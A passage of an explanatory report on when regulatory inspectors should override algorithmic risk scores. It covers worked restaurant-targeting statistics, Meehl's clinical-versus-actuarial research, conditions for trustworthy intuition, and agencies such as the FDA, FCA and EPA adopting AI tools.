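# Expert judgement and statistical evidence in regulatory enforcement: when inspectors should override algorithms

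## What do inspectors decide, and where do algorithms come in?

Regulatory enforcement means detecting, investigating and penalising breaches of the rules that a public agency administers. Restaurants, banks, chemical plants and taxpayers are all subject to such rules, and no agency has enough staff to check everyone all the time. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees food, medicines and medical devices, carried out more than 17,000 inspections in fiscal year 2025, and the FDA (2026) still describes its inspection resources as finite.

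Agencies have long used rotas, complaints and their inspectors' experience to choose where to look. In this report, "inspector" means any trained official who examines a regulated firm or person, including tax auditors and financial supervisors. Many agencies now also use algorithms. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report to a US federal body that studies how agencies work, gives the example of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which uses machine learning to pick out suspicious filings and possible insider trading. Inspectors usually keep the power to disagree with the algorithm. It is harder to say when they should use that power, and the answer depends first on which decision the algorithm is used for.

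### Three decisions

An enforcement case involves three decisions: whom to inspect (targeting), what the inspection found, and what to do about it. Hazardous waste enforcement in the United States shows the scale. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Trends in Resource Conservation and Recovery Act State-Level Enforcement Data* (2026) covered 6,827 sites that produce large quantities of such waste, in every state except California, where inspection records were missing. From 2020 through 2024, EPA and state inspectors visited 5,499 of these sites, or 81%. They made 8,800 inspections, including repeat visits, and found at least one violation in 4,661. The agencies then took 5,156 enforcement actions. Most were informal, a letter or a phone call. The other 861 were formal, and 535 of those included a penalty.

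People exercise judgement at every stage. Under the EPA's standard plan, every large site gets a visit once in five years, but somebody still decides which sites come first and which get a second visit. Fifteen states also had permission, for at least a year, to inspect fewer large sites and spend the time elsewhere. Enforcement varies too. The EPA led 8% of the inspections, but those inspections produced 23% of the formal actions, and the median penalty was $18,750, against $11,999 where a state led. The Inspector General did not look for causes. Federal inspectors may get the worse cases, so the gap does not prove that they treat the same case more harshly.

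The FDA records what its investigators find separately from how it responds. Investigators list their observations on Form 483, and Mondaq's *FDA’s One-Day Inspection Pilot* explains that this form is not a final determination. The agency then classifies the inspection as calling for no action, voluntary action or official action, and may go on to a warning letter, a seizure or a court case.

Mistakes do different kinds of harm at each stage. Visiting a compliant firm wastes a day of the inspector's time and disrupts the firm, while skipping a violator leaves the hazard in place, usually without anyone finding out. A wrong finding forces a firm to defend itself against a breach it did not commit, and a missed breach gives it a clean record it has not earned. When the inspector decides how to respond, the penalty may be out of proportion to the breach. If it is too light, violation can be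 profitable, which is why EPA policy is that penalties should exceed the violator's gain. An inspector who follows a hunch about where to go next therefore risks only a wasted visit, but needs much stronger evidence to fine someone.

### Building a risk score

Most algorithms in this field are used for targeting, and most of them produce a risk score, a number computed from recorded data that estimates how likely a violation is or how serious it would be. Boston has piloted such a score for restaurants. The restaurant example below uses an imaginary city and invented figures.

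The city has 1,000 restaurants and enough inspectors for 200 visits in the next three months. Its analysts start with the records of past inspections, with one row per visit. Each row has a label, which records whether the inspector found a serious violation, such as meat stored too warm. It also has features, which are facts the city had on record before the visit. Suppose the features are the number of serious violations at the previous inspection, the number of complaints in the past year, and the years since the last inspection. Including a fact learned only during the visit would make the score look excellent on old data, but the city wouldn't have that fact when choosing where to inspect next.

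Next they fit a model, which means choosing weights for the features so that the predicted probabilities match the past labels as closely as possible. A common and simple choice is logistic regression, where the probability of a serious violation is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and z is a weighted sum. In this city the fitted sum is

z = −2.2 + 0.8 × (past violations) + 0.5 × (complaints) + 0.3 × (years since last visit).

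A restaurant with two past violations and one complaint, last visited a year ago, has z = 0.2 and so a score of about 0.55. One with no violations or complaints, also last visited a year ago, has z = −1.9 and a score of about 0.13. More elaborate models combine the features in ways that are harder to interpret, but they produce the same kind of score.

The analysts then rank all 1,000 restaurants from highest to lowest and draw a line under the 200th, whose score is 0.28. The line falls there because the city has enough inspectors for 200 visits, not because anyone decided that danger begins at 0.28. If half the inspectors left, the line would move up to the 100th place, and the restaurant ranked 150th would drop off the list even though nothing in its kitchen had changed.

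One simple way to check such a ranking is to see whether violations become rarer further down it. Data Science for Social Good, a fellowship programme, built an early trial score for hazardous-waste inspections and found that the share of facilities with violations fell as the scores fell.

### Reading the results

Suppose someone inspected every kitchen on the same day and found 150 restaurants with a serious violation. The list would compare with those results like this.

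| | In violation | Compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for a visit | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 740 | 800 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which a violation is present, here 150 of 1,000, or 15%. The hit rate is the share of inspections that find a violation. Inspectors who visit the flagged restaurants find violations on 90 of 200 visits, a hit rate of 45%. The same staff would have found violations on about 30 of 200 random visits, so using the score triples the number of hits.

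The false positive rate is the share of compliant restaurants that the algorithm flags, which here is 110 of 850, or about 13%. More than half of the flagged restaurants are still compliant, because the city has so many compliant restaurants that even 13% of them outnumber the violators on the list. Inspectors in this city therefore have good reason to visit a flagged restaurant, but little reason to assume it is breaking the rules.

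The hit rate can mislead too. Suppose the top 100 restaurants include 55 of the violators. If the city cuts its visits from 200 to 100, its hit rate rises from 45% to 55%, but it misses 95 violators instead of 60. An agency can improve its hit rate by inspecting less, so the rate means little without the number of visits.

A larger difficulty is that the real city has only the top row of this table, because it learns about violations only where inspectors go. Researchers call this gap in the data selective labels. The city has no record of the 60 violators in the lower rows, so it cannot work out its base rate from its hit rate. Similarly, the 53% hit rate for hazardous-waste inspections does not mean that 53% of the sites were in breach, because 1,328 sites had no inspection and others had several.

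The gap also affects next year's model, because analysts fit it to the results of this year's visits. If inspectors never enter a new type of business, such as kitchens that only cook for delivery, there are no results to show whether its low scores were right. If an inspector misses a serious problem by not opening the fridge, the restaurant is wrongly recorded as clean, which makes later targeting less accurate. Visiting some low-ranked restaurants at random would supply some of the missing results, but inspectors would find fewer serious problems, because only 60 of the 800 unflagged restaurants (7.5%) have any.

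### Overriding in two directions

An upward override means inspecting or escalating a case that the algorithm ranked low. A downward override means dropping or softening a case that it ranked high. An inspector who saw a restaurant's delivery van standing in the sun with its refrigeration off might add that restaurant to the inspection list. Another might remove a restaurant because the owner responsible for all its violations sold it last month. Both inspectors are acting on private information, which is relevant information that an inspector has and the algorithm's data do not contain.

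When the number of visits is fixed, each restaurant an inspector adds to the list displaces another. If the aim is to find as many serious violations as possible, the added restaurant must be more likely to have a violation than the one it replaces. The last restaurant on the list has a 28% chance, so replacing it with a restaurant whose true chance is 20% makes the list worse, even though 20% is above the city's average. But the score in this example measures only how likely a violation is, so an inspector might reasonably put a hospital canteen, where a violation could do more harm, ahead of a coffee bar with a higher score.

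An agency can learn a fair amount from its ordinary records about the cases its inspectors add, but very little about the ones they remove. If an inspector adds a low-ranked restaurant, the visit shows whether the inspector was right. If an inspector drops a high-ranked one, the city doesn't find out what was in the kitchen because nobody visits.

### What agencies were using in 2026

The FDA (2026) announced on 6 May that in April it had begun piloting one-day assessments of lower-risk facilities alongside its standard inspections. It selects sites by product type, past inspection results and how the facility operates. According to the trade publication BioSpace, the then commissioner, Marty Makary, said that the agency was using artificial intelligence to identify the low-risk sites. Unlike the restaurant score, this system selects sites for lighter inspection, so the main danger is that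 it rates a dangerous site as safe. To guard against this, the FDA excludes higher-risk and complex facilities and lets investigators extend the visit or widen its scope. Extending a visit is an upward override, and a fairly well-informed one because the investigator is already on site.

By late April 2026 the FDA had completed about 46 of these assessments. Most ended with no action indicated, and some ran past one day because investigators had seen something significant. The clean results could mean that the FDA chose low-risk sites well, or that the visits were too short to find violations. Full inspections at a sample of similar sites would help to distinguish these explanations. The FDA said that it was developing measures of success, including how often visits escalate, but as of mid-May it had published no protocol or detailed guidance for the pilot, according to Mondaq's *FDA's One-Day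 Inspectional Assessments Pilot* (2026). It also plans to feed the results into its risk models, where a violation missed in a one-day visit would be recorded as a clean result.

Other parts of the FDA use AI for more than targeting. The law firm Skadden, reporting on a 2026 conference, wrote that FDA officials acknowledged using AI in connection with warning letters about promotional materials, which are part of the agency's enforcement response. Steven Musser, a senior FDA food official, said that an inspection driven entirely by AI was still theoretical.

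The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms and markets, has broader plans. In a June speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, its chief executive said that the FCA was exploring "agentic" AI as a first responder in wholesale markets, where the FCA takes in a billion rows of data a day (Rathi, 2026). Agentic systems carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In an autumn speech reported by National Law Review (2026), Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said that it intended to become an "agentic regulator". She described an agent to supervise around 9,000 small firms that report wholesale transactions, and tools to oversee 60,000 legal and accounting firms that come under the FCA's anti-money-laundering remit in 2028. The FCA was still building both, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and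 poor practice for UK firms* (2026), which dates the speech to 19 October.

The FCA was already using more modest tools. *AI for growth*, an earlier FCA speech, mentions analytics that help identify bad actors, more than 2,240 alerts about unauthorised business in a year, and predictive AI that gives contact staff information.

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA's board, recommended that AI agents compare options and prepare actions for a supervisor to approve, but not act alone while people monitor the outcomes. People would still decide on intervention and enforcement. But an agent that watches every firm changes the targeting problem, because supervisors' time to follow up alerts becomes the scarce resource. If market abuse is rare, even a low false positive rate will produce many false alarms, just as most of the flagged restaurants turned out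 to be compliant.

An agency can announce far more AI systems than it uses, as the EPA's counts illustrate. E&E News' *EPA use of artificial intelligence skyrockets* (2025) found 103 entries in the agency's internal list, up from 17 the previous December, but the list included systems that staff had only designed or conceived. *EPA AI Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Maslin, 2025), which the agency's chief AI officer issued in October 2025, counted 18 public uses as of August 2024 and described the enforcement-targeting model as a proof of concept. The 2025 inventory, published in February 2026, has 82 entries. The counts can exceed actual use partly because EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* covers any scenario in which AI is "designed, developed, procured or used".

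National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) found that only one of the entries was both in use and "high-impact", the federal label for uses that need extra controls. That tool ranks large hazardous-waste sites, the same class of site as in the figures above, for inspection. It relies on past compliance records, which have gaps because of selective labels. A second high-impact tool, not yet in use, would review documents, photos and videos for breaches of lead-paint rules. The EPA also plans to have AI draft enforcement actions in lead-paint cases, with officials making the final determination.

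### The dispute

People who trust the scores fear that discretion wastes good predictions. If a ranked list triples the hit rate, every visit an inspector diverts to a site less likely to be in violation leaves some violator uninspected, and an inspector's confidence doesn't guarantee that the chosen site is a better prospect. Officials can be slow to accept a model even when its record is good. The E&E Lab, a University of Chicago group, built a model to predict hazardous-waste violations. The lab says regulators remained unconvinced after the model had substantially exceeded the EPA's historical hit rate, and that it then proposed a direct contest between the model's choices and those of the agency's staff.

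Defenders of the inspectors reply that a score contains only what somebody recorded, and that it can hide what a trained person sees on walking in. Musser raised a similar worry at the FDA conference, that an AI tool may report that a substance is dangerous according to a hundred papers and not according to three, without assessing whether the three are the better studies. Karanicolas adds that agencies that rely on AI may give up some of their own expertise over time, and that a human check on an automated decision is not always meaningful.

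## Why do statistical rules usually predict better than experts, and when can expertise be trusted?

Decades before regulators had risk scores, the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) whether a trained person or a formula predicts better from the same facts. Recht (2025) explains Meehl's terms in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. Clinical judgement is the informal process in a specialist's head. A mechanical rule is a step-by-step procedure that a computer could carry out, and an actuarial rule is a mechanical rule based on how often something happened in past cases. The restaurant score is an actuarial rule. An inspector who reads the same three numbers in a file and picks which kitchens to visit is making a clinical judgement.

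Some psychologists of the time denied that past rates could be used to predict what one person would do. Recht quotes Gordon Allport, who argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport thought each one was certain to reoffend or certain not to, for reasons in that person's own life. An inspector who insists that a firm is not like others with the same score is making Allport's argument. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered this kind of argument in 1952, writing about medicine. He pointed out that if every patient were unique, doctors could learn nothing from their earlier patients either. This is a good answer to anyone who appeals to experience, because experience is also a set of past cases. It does not settle whether people or formulas make better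 use of those cases, and Meehl looked for studies that had tried both.

### A century of comparisons

The earliest study Meehl found was about parole. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, and gave each man one point for every favourable fact. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

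Burgess also compared the points with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. Predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 85% of the time for the first psychiatrist, 80% for the second and 86% for the points, with the cutoff at ten. Predictions that he would break it were right 30%, 51% and 51% of the time, respectively. The formula therefore only matched the better psychiatrist on each type of prediction, to within a percentage point, but neither psychiatrist matched it on both. It also gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

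Meehl's book reviewed about 20 comparisons between clinicians' predictions and those of statistical formulas. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas were more accurate in almost every one, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the best-known review, by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, pooled 136 studies comparing clinicians with formulas. The formula was clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. A smaller 2006 review, which Recht also reports, found similar results across 48 predictions, with 52% favouring the formula, 38% close and 10% favouring the clinician.

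In nearly half of the studies that Grove and colleagues reviewed in 2000, experts and formulas predicted about equally well. This favours the formula if it costs less than an expert's time, but it also means that an agency may buy a scoring system and choose no better than before. The evidence is also indirect, because the studies covered human health and behaviour, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Field comparisons of inspectors with algorithms are a better guide to inspecting kitchens and waste sites.

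Formulas can predict well without good weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes put the facts on a common scale, weighted them equally, and found that the sums still predicted better than the experts. Burgess's points worked similarly. For the restaurants, an equal-weight rule could add up past violations, complaints and years since the last visit.

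Such a rule makes some mistakes. A restaurant with two past violations, no complaints and a visit one year ago gets 3 points. One with no violations, one complaint and a visit three years ago gets 4, although the fitted score puts their chances at 43% and 31%. But a restaurant that looks bad on all three counts ranks near the top under either rule. Accuracy depends mostly on picking facts that matter and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the risk, which people who know kitchens can do. An agency with too few records to fit weights could therefore start with a checklist.

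### The cost of inconsistency

A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, but people often don't. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 demonstration by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians read personality-test profiles and judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted an equation to each clinician's judgements to estimate how much weight the clinician usually gave to each of 11 test scales. On new cases, the equation was almost always more accurate than the clinician. It contained no knowledge that the clinician lacked, and differed mainly in applying the clinician's usual weights every time.

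The cost of such variation is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose an inspector's judgements are the sum of a sensible rule and random variation that has nothing to do with the firm. Then

r(inspector) = r(rule) × √s

where r is the correlation with what is really in the kitchen, and s is the share of the variation in the inspector's judgements that comes from the rule. If the rule alone would reach a correlation of 0.50, and half of the variation is random, the inspector reaches only about 0.35.

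Inspectors do vary in this way. Ibanez and Toffel, in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analysed 12,017 food-safety inspections in Alaska and two US counties. Citations fell by 3.73% for every hour the inspector had already spent inspecting that day. At that rate, a kitchen that would get 2.4 citations first thing in the morning would get about 2.1 after four hours of other inspections. They compared visits by the same inspector to the same establishment, so a strict inspector or a permanently dirty kitchen could not explain the fall. Citations for critical violations, the ones that contribute most directly to illness, fell by 2.86% an hour, though this result was statistically less certain.

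Visits that might run past the end of the inspector's usual shift produced 5.0% fewer citations. They were also 4.3% shorter, while citations per hour hardly changed, which points more to inspectors wanting to get home than to inspectors being too tired to notice violations. The effect seems confined to less serious violations. Each extra violation at the previous kitchen was also associated with about 1.7% more citations at the next one.

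*Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017), an earlier version of the study, tested whether the result could arise because inspectors visit the worst places first. It found that places with worse records were inspected very slightly later in the day, which would make the measured effect smaller. The analysis also controlled for the time of day, in case kitchens get cleaner by the afternoon, though the inspectors interviewed thought kitchens were more likely to get dirtier. The study's best-known estimate, that inspectors could detect 11% more violations, should be treated with more caution. It assumes that agencies remove the effects of the daily schedule and also double the extra strictness inspectors show after visiting a bad kitchen, and it is hard to see how an agency would do the latter.

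Inspectors' familiarity with a restaurant also affects how many violations they report. In Florida's raw data for 2003 to 2010, Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than inspectors who had been there before. Some of that gap may come from which restaurants get a new inspector. Ibanez and Toffel, who controlled for more factors, found that returning inspectors cited about 11% fewer violations than new ones.

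These figures all concern what inspectors record during a visit, so they do not show that inspectors choose firms inconsistently. But inconsistent recording affects the algorithm, because a risk score fitted to inspection results partly reflects who inspected and at what time. A restaurant that happened to get late visits from a familiar inspector has a cleaner record than it deserves, and the score will consistently reproduce that error. Burgess could check predictions against later crimes, but a food agency checks its predictions against its own inspectors' findings, which are subject to the same errors.

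### The terms of the contest

Consistency helps to explain why formulas do well against people, but Recht argues that the result follows almost by definition from how Meehl set up the comparison. In his setup, the question has a short list of possible answers, the person and the formula get the same machine-readable facts, and only their average score over many cases counts.

To see why these terms matter, suppose that 40 restaurants have exactly the same record, and that 10 of them have a serious violation. A forecaster gives each restaurant a probability p, and the judge scores it with the Brier score, (p − y)², where y is 1 for a violation and 0 for none. Lower is better. If the share in violation is q, and the forecaster gives every restaurant the same p, the average score is

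q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p = q. The best that anyone can do with identical records is to say 25% for all 40, which scores 0.1875. That is a statistical rule. An inspector who says 50% for half of them and 0% for the other half, on a hunch unrelated to the state of the kitchens, scores 0.25 on average.

Now suppose the hunch comes from something real, and all 10 violators are in the half the inspector suspected. The inspector's score improves to 0.125 and beats the formula's, because the inspector has information the formula lacks. Meehl's terms exclude this advantage by requiring that the formula get the same information. The formula would then treat the restaurants as two groups of 20 and also score 0.125.

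Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the general point that once someone has fixed how to score decisions, the score determines which decisions are best. An agency that counts violations will want the most likely violators at the top of its list. If it counts illnesses prevented, a hospital canteen moves up the list. The formula can serve either aim, but people have to choose which one.

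The proof shows only that the best possible prediction, worked out after all the results are in, is a statistical one, so the score an agency has bought may still not beat the inspectors it employs. The agency has to estimate q from past cases, and Recht notes that this can go wrong because of too few facts, too many facts, missing data, or rates that change after analysts have fitted the model. Technology companies constantly retrain their systems because rates change, while some medical risk scores stay the same for decades even though they lose their value within years. Regulators also have the problem of selective labels. The evidence that formulas predict better in practice therefore comes from the 136 studies and others like them rather than from the proof.

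Enforcement decisions meet the conditions to very different degrees. Choosing restaurants for routine visits comes close, because the relevant answer is yes or no, the records are already in a database, and an agency that makes 200 visits a quarter can reasonably care about the total across all of them. Choosing tax returns for audit is similar, with many more cases.

An inspector's decisions on site are more mixed. To decide whether a fridge is too warm, the inspector compares a thermometer reading with a legal limit. This is a mechanical rule, but it involves no prediction, so there is no need to choose between judgement and statistics. Why a chemical plant keeps having small leaks is an open question with no fixed list of answers, and Meehl thought expertise indispensable for such questions.

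Penalties are the least suited to statistical rules, because they can take many values and because the firm has a claim to a decision about its own conduct, whatever firms with similar records have done. Recht makes the related point that people subject to a decision care more about how it affects them than about the average outcome.

### Broken legs

Meehl recognised that a person may know a decisive fact that is not in the data. In his book's example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance of a cinema visit near zero. An inspector claims to know a similarly decisive fact when dropping a restaurant from the inspection list because the owner responsible for its violations has sold it.

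The broken-leg example is persuasive because it is clear without statistics that a broken leg would keep someone from going to the cinema, and the injury is easy to verify. A manager's evasiveness on the phone is a much weaker reason for overriding the algorithm, since evasive managers may run clean kitchens and nobody has counted how many do.

Meehl did not deny that clinicians could notice such things. He proposed recording the cases where a clinician claims an exception and counting how often the claim is right. He wrote that "the actuary will have the final word", in the sense that if the clinician still does worse than the table, the claims deserve no weight, however sure the clinician feels.

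Critics of discretion go further and say that people see too many "broken legs", facts that seem to justify overriding the rule. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make more bad ones than good ones. Even a sharp-eyed inspector can do this. Suppose that 4 of the 200 restaurants on the city's list have changed so much that they are now certain to be compliant. The inspector spots all 4, but also drops 10 others for reasons that don't predict compliance.

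Each restaurant the inspector drops is replaced by one from just below the line, with about a 27% chance of a serious violation. The 4 correct swaps together gain about 1.1 violations. The other 10 dropped restaurants each had about a 46% chance, so swapping them loses about 1.9, and the list ends up worse even though the inspector found every real exception. To improve the list in this example, the inspector would have to make fewer than about one and a half mistaken drops for every correct one.

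That ratio varies with how steeply the scores fall. Near the bottom of the list, the dropped restaurant and its replacement have almost the same chance, so a mistaken swap does very little harm. Still, the ratio suggests that an inspector should need a stronger reason to drop the restaurant ranked third than the one ranked 195th.

An exception that keeps coming up should become part of the formula. Changes of ownership appear in licence records, so the city could add them to the formula and use the data to estimate how much they matter. Inspectors would then need to judge only the facts that are too rare or too new for such an estimate.

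### When intuition is skill

Besides spotting exceptions, experts also use intuition. Some inspectors say that they can walk into a plant and know that something is wrong. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein considered when to trust this kind of judgement. Kahneman had long studied how intuition fails, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which something in the scene matches a pattern in the expert's memory, even if the expert can't name it.

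Expert judgement can therefore be trusted only when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable signs of what is going on, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders meet both conditions fairly well. Stock pickers do not, because the share price would already reflect any reliable public sign. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that the two conditions are connected, since experience can give accurate feedback only where the task is predictable.

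Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because people have no inner signal that separates a skilled intuition from a lucky guess or a prejudice. A supervisor deciding whether to back an inspector's hunch will therefore learn more by asking how often the inspector has seen this kind of plant and later found out what was wrong with it than by asking how sure the inspector is.

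The two conditions also help to explain the results of the 136 studies, most of which concerned noisy problems with weak signs. Formulas do well on such problems because they detect weak signs and use them consistently. When a sign is strong and feedback is quick, people usually find it, and Kahneman and Klein know of no study in this tradition where clinicians missed a very strong sign that the formula used. Formulas also do better than people on highly predictable tasks, where the main danger is a brief lapse of attention.

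A food inspector meets both conditions inside the kitchen. Warm meat and mouse droppings are reliable signs, and the inspector can open the fridge and check within a minute. The task resembles grain inspection, which the psychologist James Shanteau put on a 1992 list of occupations where experts perform well. An inspector who can be right to distrust a kitchen after two minutes inside can still be a poor judge of which kitchen to visit next, because the signs available from the office are weak and the inspector gets feedback only on the kitchens that someone visits.

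Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. Inspectors do not cause the violations they find, but one who distrusts a certain kind of restaurant may search it harder, find more violations, and take the result as proof of good judgement.

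Tax auditors have a mixed record, since auditors appear on both Shanteau's list of good performers and his list of poor ones. Kahneman and Klein explain that an auditor who is skilled with "hard" data, such as the sums customers owe a firm, may do much less well with "soft" data, such as signs of fraud. Shanteau told them this personally, so it is informed opinion rather than measurement, but the two conditions make it plausible. Ledgers follow rules, and an auditor who suspects a mismatch can trace it. People who commit fraud try to remove the signs, a suspicion may take years to confirm, and auditors may never hear about the fraud they missed. An auditor's reading of the accounts therefore deserves more trust than the same auditor's impression that the finance director was lying.

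Selecting tax returns to audit from a large pool suits a formula even better. Kahneman and Klein give lending as a parallel, where few borrowers default, the warning signs are weak, and algorithms have largely replaced loan officers, making decisions faster and fairer. But if tax evaders change their methods, past rates become a worse guide, and both the auditor's experience and the formula go out of date.

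A nuclear inspector with years in similar plants may well develop real skill at spotting faults in pumps, valves and pipes, because this equipment obeys physics and a test can soon show whether a suspicion about a vibrating pump was right. But severe accidents are so rare that most inspectors will never see one, so they cannot learn from experience what a plant is like in the months before one. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports had lost some of their heat shielding. The firefighters were experts at fires but had never had the chance to learn about a fire in those conditions.

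An algorithm is no better than an expert at estimating the probability of a meltdown, because it needs many similar cases and a measurable outcome, and a handful of accidents in very different reactors provide neither. An inspector may still be able to notice an odd reading, which is much easier than estimating that probability. Kahneman and Klein count the ability to recognise that a situation fits no familiar pattern as a mark of real expertise.

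### Models that read notes and photographs

In Meehl's day, someone had to turn an observation into a number or a tick before a formula could use it. Meehl noted that even in 1986 computers could barely recognise printed characters. Recht observes that language models can now process detailed health records, so the range of machine-readable facts keeps growing. Regulators are moving in the same direction. The EPA, for example, plans to use the lead-paint tool on documents, photos and videos.

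This changes Meehl's term about data. Suppose an inspector records that a restaurant's van was standing in the sun with its refrigeration off. With the old score, only the inspector could act on that. A model that reads inspection notes can use this information for every restaurant with a similar note, even if the inspector who wrote it gave it no further thought. Some broken legs are then no longer known only to the inspector. The inspector's remaining advantage is information that never reaches the file, such as a smell or something outside the frame of a photograph.

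The other terms do not change. Even when a model can analyse photographs, choosing a penalty is still not a yes-or-no question, and the average is still not the right way to judge a decision about one firm.

It is also less clear that the old evidence applies to such a model. If analysts use it only to turn notes into facts, such as "refrigeration off: yes", and then count how often those facts went with violations, the result is an actuarial rule of the kind Meehl defended. If an agency instead asks a language model to read the whole file and say how risky the restaurant looks, the answer is closer to a well-read colleague's opinion, because it does not come from a count of the agency's own cases. That opinion may be excellent, and may be right about a fact too rare to have been counted. But the studies that Grove and colleagues pooled in 2000 are not evidence of its accuracy, and Meehl's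 demand to keep predictions and see how often they come true applies to the model as much as to a clinician.

An agency also needs to check that the model is consistent. An ordinary score gives two restaurants with the same three numbers the same result. But two inspectors may describe the same dirty floor in different words, and the model may rate their notes differently. The agency can test this easily by running the same note twice, and then again in a different wording. A tired inspector may also write shorter notes, just as late visits produce fewer citations, and even a perfectly consistent model cannot recover what the inspector left out.

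These models therefore depend on people who still look carefully. Recht warns that professionals who defer too often to mechanical rules lose their expertise, and that their work becomes drudgery. If inspectors come to record only what the form asks for, their notes will contain little more than the old database did, and there will be little reason to feed them to the model.

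## When should a regulator act on a problem that the statistics do not show?

A dangerous firm can have a clean record for several reasons besides sparse inspection notes. The problem may be too new to have caused any recorded violations, as with a restaurant cooking method that no inspector has seen before. It may be so rare that a city would need decades of records to find two cases. The owner may conceal it, or inspectors may see it but not record it because the form has no box for it. A score computed from such records will rate the firm as low risk, and an inspector who suspects the firm will have too few recorded cases to distinguish a pattern from chance.

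The argument for letting the inspector act anyway is that the lack of a pattern is weak evidence that a firm is safe if an unsafe firm would show no pattern either. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it, is an example. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* recounts that in 1956, the year before the launch, an employee of the manufacturer took samples home to his pregnant wife, and their daughter was born without ears. The drug then seemed to have a good safety record for four years, because nobody had connected the birth defects to it.

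Bayes's rule gives a way to work out how much a clean record should reassure an agency. To update the odds that a hazard exists, multiply them by

(chance of a clean record if the hazard exists) / (chance of a clean record if it does not).

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that 1% of a city's restaurants have a certain hazard, and a 90% chance that none do. Inspectors then visit 300 restaurants at random and find nothing. If a visit always reveals the hazard, the chance of 300 clean visits in a city that has it is 0.99^300, or about 5%, and the inspector should lower the 10% estimate to about 0.5%. But if owners hide the hazard and a visit reveals it only one time in ten, the chance of 300 clean visits is about 74%, and the estimate should fall only to 7.6%. The records would be identical in both cases because the database does not show how likely a visit is to reveal the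 hazard, which an experienced inspector may know.

### What 300 clean inspections rule out

Even when inspectors miss nothing, a clean record rules out less than people tend to assume. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) warned surgeons who reported no deaths in a series of operations not to conclude that the technique was safe. They recommended the rule of three, a rule of thumb from a 1983 paper.

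If the true violation rate is p, the chance that n random inspections all come back clean is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is usually taken to be the one at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3, near enough, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So

p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 clean inspections, the true violation rate may still be about 1%. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*, gives equivalent figures for drug trials, where the true rate of a side effect may be up to 3% after 100 patients without it and up to 0.3% after 1,000.

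The rule assumes that the agency picked the 300 firms at random. If they came from the top of a ranked list, the agency can learn little from the result about the firms further down. The rule also assumes that inspectors find every violation at the firms they visit. If they find only a share d, the limit rises to 3/(nd), so inspectors who miss half of the violations can rule out only rates above 2%.

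Some harms do appear in the data, but too rarely for anyone to be sure of a pattern. Suppose that 1% of ordinary plants have a serious leak each year, and that a new kind of valve doubles this to 2%. By the usual standards, a study should have no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if the valve makes no difference, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if there is one. The number of plants needed in each group is then

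n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99] / (0.02 − 0.01)²

which comes to about 2,300. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% standard and the 0.84 to the 80% standard. An agency with 300 plants of each kind would have less than a one in five chance of detecting that the valve had doubled the risk. Its analysts could truthfully report that they had found no significant difference, and a manager could easily misread this as a finding that the valve was safe.

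### When a suspicion is worth a visit

An agency that waits for 2,300 plants of each kind is also making a decision, and people may get hurt in the meantime. The usual way to compare waiting with acting is to act when

p × L > C

where p is the probability of harm, L is the loss that acting would avert and C is the cost of acting. Dividing by L gives the lowest probability at which acting is worthwhile, C/L.

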